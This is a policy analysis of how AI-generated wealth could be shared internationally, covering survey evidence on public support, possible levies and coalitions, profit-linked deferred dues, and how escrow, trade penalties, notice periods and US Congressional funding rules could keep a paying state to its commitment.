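The most direct evidence on sharing AI wealth worldwide comes from *Built on Shared Knowledge*, a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries that the Collective Intelligence Project ran with the Windfall Trust. Respondents came from Prolific, an online panel, and 67% were under 35. They were also more urban and more comfortable with technology than most people, so the results don't represent any country's voters.

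When asked why AI's benefits should be shared, 46% of respondents chose the reason that AI is built on shared human knowledge, 32% chose compensation for lost jobs, and 13% chose payment for personal data. Compensation was the most popular reason in Europe (41% to 39%) and in the Middle East and North Africa.

Their preferences for spending the money varied with the question. If AI automated many local jobs, 57% would want free public services for their community and only 10% would want cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver resources, 67% chose cash sent directly to people and 9% chose government grants or better public services. The project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them. Corruption was the most common worry about such a fund, at 48.7%.

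Asked who should come first, 64% of respondents said they would start with the poorest regions even if AI had not caused their poverty, and 55% would give more to fewer people in real need. But the questions the project reports cover how to run an existing fund, not what respondents would pay into it.

In a larger study published in 2025, Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries, with follow-up surveys of 8,000 people in the United States and four European countries. They described a worldwide carbon price that would fund an equal basic income of about $30 a month for everyone. About three-quarters of Europeans and just over half of Americans supported it, although the researchers told Americans that a typical person in their country would lose about $85 a month.

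The researchers also tested whether people were merely being polite. In one experiment, respondents reported only how many policies on a list they supported, so nobody could tell whether the global scheme was one of them. The results showed no sign that people had exaggerated their support. Majorities were also willing to sign a real petition. (Fabre is also a co-author of the Sustainable Union plan, so he has a stake in the answer.)

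Support can still fall when voters face an actual charge and a campaign against it. In October 2018 a poll in Washington State found 50% in favour of a carbon fee and 36% against. Opponents, mostly oil companies, spent more than $31 million, and in November about 57% of voters rejected the fee. The fee revenue would have stayed in the state. A campaign against an AI levy could also argue that the money would go abroad, that corrupt officials might take it and that China was paying nothing.

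The cost per voter would be much lower than in Fabre's study, which makes an AI levy easier to defend. But a small levy gives its supporters less to campaign for. Many people may approve of sharing AI revenue with poorer countries without changing their vote over it, so a government can safely ignore their support.

### A coalition without the United States

Willing states could start without the others. In June 2025 France, Spain, Kenya, Barbados, Somalia, Benin, Sierra Leone, and Antigua and Barbuda signed an accord on new charges for private jets and for business-class and first-class tickets. Laurence Tubiana, who co-leads the task force behind the accord, has urged governments to consider a levy on AI too, according to e-mc2.gr's *Tax on AI and crypto could fund climate action*. She conceded that companies might move their data centres to avoid it.

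A coalition would do better to charge AI sales to its own residents than to charge data centres, because a model can serve those residents from almost anywhere. If these sales came to $100 billion a year, a 2% charge would raise about $2 billion. Giving half of that to the common pool would provide $1 billion, or 20 cents for each of 5 billion people. That is too little to be worth sending as a dividend, but it could pay for some training and computing in the poorest countries.

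The members would also be doing much of what the United States punishes countries for. Bunn argues in *Digital Services Taxes State of Play* that countries should collect value-added tax on digital services, because digital services taxes raise little, fall largely on consumers and invite trade threats. A coalition could apply its ordinary VAT rate to AI subscriptions and set aside part of the proceeds. Consumers would pay most of the tax, so it would barely reduce developers' profits. Trump has attacked VAT too, but a widespread tax that treats local and foreign companies alike is much harder to single out.

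Acting together would give members some protection. The United States can threaten one small exporting country with tariffs at little cost to itself, but a tariff on the whole European Union would raise prices for many American buyers. In June the European Commission defended its members' right to levy digital taxes and promised a quick response to any American measures, according to Interia Biznes' *UE zareagowała na groźby USA*.

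The coalition's treaty would also need a rule for when it takes effect. Pillar One, the OECD plan to reassign profits, gave each country points according to how many of the affected multinationals had their headquarters there. Pillar One needed ratification by countries with 600 of the 999 points, and the United States held 486, so the plan could not take effect without US ratification. A coalition could avoid this veto by requiring a fixed number of members, such as ten, whoever they are.

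### Selling something the payer wants

Recipient states could offer to give up their digital taxes in return for a share of AI revenue. A similar deal has worked before. In June 2021 the United States announced tariffs over several countries' digital taxes and immediately suspended them. Austria, France, Italy, Spain and Britain agreed to a compromise that October, and the United States ended its actions against them in November, according to the timeline in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Section 301 investigation digital services taxes*. The five countries kept their taxes while they waited for Pillar One, which never took effect.

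The offer is worth much less now that Canada and India have repealed their digital services taxes for nothing, because Washington has little reason to pay other countries to do the same. In Law360's *Digital Services Taxes May Give Leverage In US Trade Deals* (2026), the lawyer Robert Chase says that before Trump's second term he did not think countries were willing to repeal their taxes in a deal with the United States. Countries that still have a tax might get something for repealing it if they negotiated together. But most of these countries are rich, and they would probably keep the payment.

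Help with chip controls is a better thing to sell, because the United States can't easily get it through threats. A country threatened with tariffs may promise to inspect shipments and then inspect them badly. Washington could instead pay a transit country, say, $100 million a year, releasing the money only for completed inspections. That is a small sum compared with the $3.2 billion of servers missing from Malaysia's export records for 2024–25. Congress could treat the payment as security spending, which is far easier to defend at home than a dividend for foreigners.

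But the money would go to ports that smugglers use, and a poor landlocked country would get nothing. Recipients could jointly insist on the matching rule described earlier, under which each dollar for a strategic partner brings several more for the need pool. They would have to agree on this before any of them signed a separate deal, and Washington has a strong incentive to approach Malaysia first.

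### A rate that starts at zero

Negotiators could also ask frontier states to pay nothing now and a growing share of AI profits later. In the next table, a frontier state owes nothing on the first $500 billion of its AI companies' combined annual profit, 2% of the next $500 billion and 5% of anything above $1 trillion.

| Combined AI profit | Amount owed | Per person, for 5 billion people |
|---|---|---|
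| $250 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $2 |
| $3 trillion | $110 billion | $22 |

Nvidia's operating profit over the past four quarters, $239 billion, is close to the figure in the first row. If its profit kept growing at its recent rate, the United States might owe something within a few years. But a government could sign today without finding any money in this year's budget. Developers that are still losing money would have less reason to fight this charge than a levy on revenue. The recipients would have a claim to payment in the outcome that matters most to them, in which AI becomes a large part of the world economy but few of their citizens earn money from it.

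Uncertainty about who will lead also makes agreement easier. Neither Washington nor Beijing knows which country will earn most from AI in 2035. An agreement could treat a frontier state that fell far behind as a recipient, which would insure each government against losing. A government confident of winning would see little value in this, and Trump has said that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

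Governments do agree to payments that are far in the future. Canada ratified the Convention on the Law of the Sea in 2003 and may make its first royalty payment in about 2036. Deferring payment is the most promising route to a large transfer, especially as one clause of a safety agreement that the United States and China wanted for other reasons. Its weakness is that the payments fall due when the companies are richest and can lobby hardest, and when the politicians in office are not the ones who signed. Alaska's lawmakers, for example, abandoned their dividend formula once it became expensive.

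A treaty could reduce that risk by requiring frontier states to publish the profit figures every year from the start, even while they owe nothing. Tax offices and recipients could then settle disputes over what counts as AI profit before any payments were due.

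## Keeping a paying state to its commitment

A government that signs a sharing treaty can stop paying later. If it acts purely out of financial self-interest, it keeps paying only while its future dues are worth less to it than what it would lose by stopping. Future dues count for less than money today, because the state can earn interest in the meantime. If dues of *D* a year grow at a rate *g* for ever and the state discounts them at a rate *r*, their present value is

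*D* / (*r* − *g*)

At a 5% discount rate, payments of $20 billion a year forever, with no growth, are worth $400 billion today. Suppose the payer has put $60 billion in escrow, where a third party holds the money and the payer forfeits it by breaking the agreement. A payer that breaks the agreement loses $60 billion but saves $400 billion, so the escrow alone cannot keep it paying.

An escrow of $400 billion would be enough to hold a paying state to its commitment, but that sum invested at 5% would earn $20 billion a year, which would cover the dues forever. A state that could deposit that much could instead give it to the recipients and owe nothing more.

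Growing dues make the temptation larger:

| Growth in dues per year | Present value of dues | Share covered by a $60bn escrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $400bn | 15% |
| 2% | $667bn | 9% |
| 4% | $2,000bn | 3% |

Few governments plan indefinitely far ahead, which makes it easier to keep them paying. A president with four years left in office would save about $71 billion by not paying dues over that time, not much more than the escrow. But every later president would also have to choose whether to keep paying.

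### When income and power grow together

Recipients want dues that rise with AI income, but growth in that income may also make the payer harder to punish. Suppose its dues start at $20 billion a year and rise by 10% a year. Leaving would cost it $25 billion a year at first in lost trade and cooperation, but this cost falls by 5% a year as AI makes the country more self-sufficient. After two years the dues are $24.2 billion and the cost of leaving is $22.6 billion, so the payer gains by leaving. If the dues had stayed at $20 billion, it would have had no reason to leave until the fifth year.

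Michel Justen considers the extreme case of this argument in *Sharing the AI Windfall*. Very advanced AI might give the leading state new weapons, enormous wealth and even protection from nuclear attack, and such a state could break nearly all its promises with few consequences. Other governments might refuse a deal merely because they believed this could happen, even if they liked the terms.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. One problem it identifies is a "power shift", which makes penalties that seem large today look small later. The other is a "type shift", a change in what the government wants, either because new people take office or the same people change their aims.

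A state's promise to pay is easier to keep than a promise not to dominate, because the state gains only money by breaking it. Recipients also notice a missed payment at once. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that AI agreements become unstable if even a brief breach could give a state a decisive advantage, which a missed dividend would not. But few governments would risk a serious conflict over missed payments, so the penalty is likely to be mild.

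Penalties could still hurt the United States. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts its lead over China at around seven months, and its AI companies still depend on foreign customers and Taiwanese factories. Patell and Guest doubt that decisive dominance is possible. Justen's argument is therefore strongest against payments due far in the future, which are also those a government is most willing to promise.

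### Paying early, handing over assets or keeping the power to resume

Recipients could ask for part of the money upfront. If the payer hands over $100 billion and its dues fall from $20 billion to $15 billion a year, the remaining dues are worth $300 billion. The recipients have secured a quarter of the deal's value, but the early payment doesn't protect the rest because, as Patell and Guest point out, a cost a state has already paid doesn't change what it prefers to do next. Early payment also moves some of the risk to the payer, since recipients could take the money and stop checking for smuggled chips.

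The payer could instead transfer assets that grow with the industry, such as shares in AI companies. If a fund held $100 billion of shares and their value rose tenfold, recipients would own $1 trillion without another payment. The frontier state would still control the companies, though, and could tax the dividends heavily or freeze the shares, as the United States froze Afghanistan's reserves. Assets outside its control are safer, but their value tracks AI wealth poorly. Foreign government bonds don't grow with the industry, and chips installed in a recipient country lose most of their value within a few years.

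Recipients might also keep the ability to resume whatever they gave up. Justen suggests that if China agreed to stop some frontier work, it could halt its programme without dismantling it and restart if the United States broke the deal.

How well a state can be held to its commitment depends on how fast another state can respond to a breach. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development, one six months behind the other. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch the halted leader. Both countries keep adding computing power, so after two years the follower would need only 5.7 months, which leaves the leader less time to notice and restart. In Gan's illustrative example, cooperation can last about 19 months, or 32 months if monitoring costs half as much.

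A recipient that pauses while the payer carries on is in a weaker position than either country in the model. The payer's lead grows, so the recipient's threat to restart probably worries the payer less each year. The recipient could catch up partly by copying, which accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress in Gan's calibration, but only if it had kept its engineers and up-to-date chips.

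The poorest countries have no AI programme to restart, but they can suspend a digital tax instead of repealing it, under a law that reinstates the tax if a dividend is 90 days late. They can also stop helping with export controls. Both steps take weeks rather than years, though the tax might lead to American tariffs.

### Why an American promise needs Congress

The Senate can approve a treaty that promises $20 billion a year, but the Constitution gives control of spending to Congress as a whole. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for Congress, cites lower-court rulings that a treaty needs a separate law to provide the funds. In 1925 one court described treaties that promised money as "ineffective to draw a dollar from the treasury". A federal appeals court also suggested in 1978 that a treaty can't impose taxes, because tax bills must start in the House of Representatives.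 Congress would therefore have to pass legislation to tax the AI companies and release the money under a sharing treaty, which it could do in a single bill.

No court has settled whether Congress would have a duty to appropriate money for payments promised in a treaty. In 1796 Alexander Hamilton argued that the House had to fund a treaty with Britain, while James Madison thought it could refuse. If Congress refused, the United States would be in default under international law, but recipients could not get an American court to order payment.

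Congress usually provides money one year at a time, including for UN dues. The accounts that pay those dues received $1.54 billion and $1.37 billion for 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues*. Schaefer (2026) puts the UN's charge to the United States for 2026 at about $2.2 billion, so an annual vote on $20 billion would be a much bigger target for opponents. Even the effect of a standing limit on payments can depend on each Congress. According to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026), lawmakers often waived their cap on peacekeeping dues until 2017, and the debt grew after that.

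Even when a legislature approves the money, the government may not pay it. Early in 2026 President Trump signed a law with $3.1 billion for international organisations, according to Particle News' *US signals first payment toward UN arrears as cash crunch intensifies*. By late February the US had paid the UN about $160 million of the more than $4 billion it owed (Reuters, 2026). It had attached conditions to the money, including further cost-cutting and steps against Chinese influence, according to Hiru News.

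Congress can reduce the number of votes the payments depend on by passing a permanent tax together with a permanent order to pay the proceeds into the fund. Payments would then continue unless lawmakers acted to stop them, and a president who wanted to repeal the law would need majorities in both houses. Congress set a small precedent in 2024, when it approved about $6.5 billion in economic aid over 20 years for the Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau. But a later Congress can repeal any such law, and a president may still delay the transfers.

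**Collection at source.** AI companies could pay the fund directly, as oil companies pay the oil-spill funds, so ministers could not divert the money. But the frontier state could pass a law releasing its companies from the obligation or forbidding them to pay. Other members could then collect part of the shortfall, as Fabre and colleagues propose for untaxed profits. If 40% of the companies' sales were in member states, members might recover $8 billion of a missing $20 billion.

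### An escrow the payer can't take back

Patell and Guest identify three difficulties with escrow: when to return the money, how much to deposit, and how to stop a powerful state from seizing it. Deciding when to return the money is easier if it secures dues than if it secures a promise of restraint. The account could always hold the next three years' dues, so the deposit would grow with them. The payer would get it back only after leaving lawfully and making its last payment. If the payer defaulted, the fund could use the $60 billion to pay recipients for three more years while they looked for other income.

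The deposit should not be the payer's own government bonds, since a state that refuses to pay its dues could refuse to honour those too. Patell and Guest suggest AI chips, housed in a country over which the payer has little control. The payer could use the chips remotely as long as it kept its commitment, so the deposit would cost it less than idle cash. At $40,000 each, $60 billion buys 1.5 million chips, which would need about 4 gigawatts of power including cooling. If the chips lasted four years, the payer would have to spend $15 billion a year replacing them.

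The host country must also be willing to seize the deposit. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, so even a nuclear power can lose control of money it keeps abroad. Fewer countries would dare to freeze the United States' money. And Russia continued its invasion of Ukraine even after losing access to five times the sum in this escrow.

### Losing votes and trade

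Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member that owes two years' dues loses its vote in the General Assembly. This threat may have prompted the United States to pay $725 million towards the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping in September this year. A UN spokesman said the payments removed the risk of losing the vote in 2027, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026), although much of the debt was still unpaid.

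The rule gives a large debtor a reason to pay just enough to keep its vote. In the AI example, the same threshold would let the payer fall almost $40 billion behind without a penalty. Losing the vote is also a weak penalty. It doesn't affect the American seat on the Security Council, so an expert quoted in GZERO Media's *The UN's major donor syndrome* considers it more symbolic than practical. Venezuela has lost its vote and still owed $38 million in February, according to The Republic (2026). An AI treaty could make votes more valuable by linking them to decisions the payer cares about, such as safety rules. It could also suspend them after one missed payment.

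Trade measures can cost the payer much more. Fabre and colleagues would let members of their proposed union vote to put tariffs on countries that stay out, and an AI treaty could use tariffs against a defaulter. If members imported $500 billion a year from the payer, a 4% tariff would raise nearly $20 billion, about as much as the missing dues. The members' own consumers would bear part of that. The payer might retaliate, and each member would prefer to leave the tariffs to the others. Recipients shouldn't count on rich members to keep the tariffs in place for long, given how quickly those countries gave way over the minimum tax.

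Fabre and colleagues would give rich states a discount when others stay out, which could increase the fund's losses if a state defaults. Suppose the United States pays $20 billion and Europe $4 billion. If Europe's dues halved when the United States left, the fund would drop from $24 billion to $2 billion. A treaty could avoid this by offering the discount only to states that join before the United States does.

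### Leaving with notice

A treaty can allow a state to leave if it gives notice and keeps paying for some years. In the United States, it is unclear who could give that notice, because the Constitution doesn't specify how the country ends a treaty. According to Mulligan, Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2018 that a president can leave an agreement approved by Congress unless the law approving it restricts withdrawal. Congress could therefore write a restriction into the law that funds the AI dues. In 2023 it similarly barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of Congress or two-thirds of the Senate, but no court has tested that law.

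US membership of the World Health Organization shows how quickly a government's aims can change. The 1948 law under which the United States joined allows it to leave with a year's notice. President Trump gave notice in 2020, and President Biden cancelled it in January 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the United States left a year later with about $260 million in dues unpaid. It is now leaving more than 30 UN bodies, according to Legis1.

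Some states keep paying after they leave an agreement. Britain left the European Union in 2020 and kept paying towards a settlement of roughly £30 billion, which covered commitments it had made as a member. It had a strong reason to pay because it wanted a trade agreement with the EU. A frontier state that wanted nothing more from the recipients would have less reason to pay.

### Combining the devices

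Suppose the payer owes $20 billion a year forever. If it stopped paying, it would forfeit the $60 billion escrow, and trade measures would cost it $10 billion a year for ten years, until members tired of them. It would also permanently lose the cooperation that the last section valued at $8 billion a year, including the recipients' promise not to charge digital taxes. This example leaves out the vote because its value is so uncertain.

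| If the payer stops at once | Present value at 5% |
|---|---|
| Escrow lost | $60bn |
| Cost of trade measures | $77bn |
| Cooperation lost | $160bn |
| Total loss | $297bn |
| Dues saved | $400bn |
| Gain from stopping | $103bn |

The payer still gains by stopping. With the same penalties, it would keep paying only if its dues were below about $15 billion a year. If it saw only a 50% chance that the others would impose trade measures and end their cooperation, its expected loss would be $179 billion and its gain from stopping would be $221 billion. If the penalties were certain but the dues grew by 2% a year, the gain would be $370 billion.

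The table omits the standing tax law and collection at source because they make stopping payment slower and politically harder but don't add a definite financial loss.

A notice period can delay a payer's exit. Suppose the payer can leave lawfully by giving five years' notice, after which it gets its escrow back and faces no trade measures. It would save $313 billion in later dues and lose cooperation worth $125 billion, a net gain of $188 billion. Stopping at once would gain it only $103 billion, so it would give notice and pay for five more years.

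The penalties can therefore make this payer serve out a notice period, but they can't keep it in the treaty forever. If the notice period is too long, the payer does better by defaulting. The next table gives the longest period it would serve, in whole years.

| Penalties the payer expects | Longest notice it would serve | Value of dues in that time | Part of the $400bn left unsecured |
|---|---|---|---|
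| Escrow only | 3 years | $54bn | $346bn |
| Escrow, plus a 50% chance of the other two | 7 years | $116bn | $284bn |
| All three for certain | 17 years | $225bn | $175bn |

At best, recipients could rely on a little over half of what the payer had promised. If AI made the payer indifferent to trade measures and lost cooperation, recipients could rely on three years of dues. If the payer could also seize the escrow, none of these penalties would secure any future payment.
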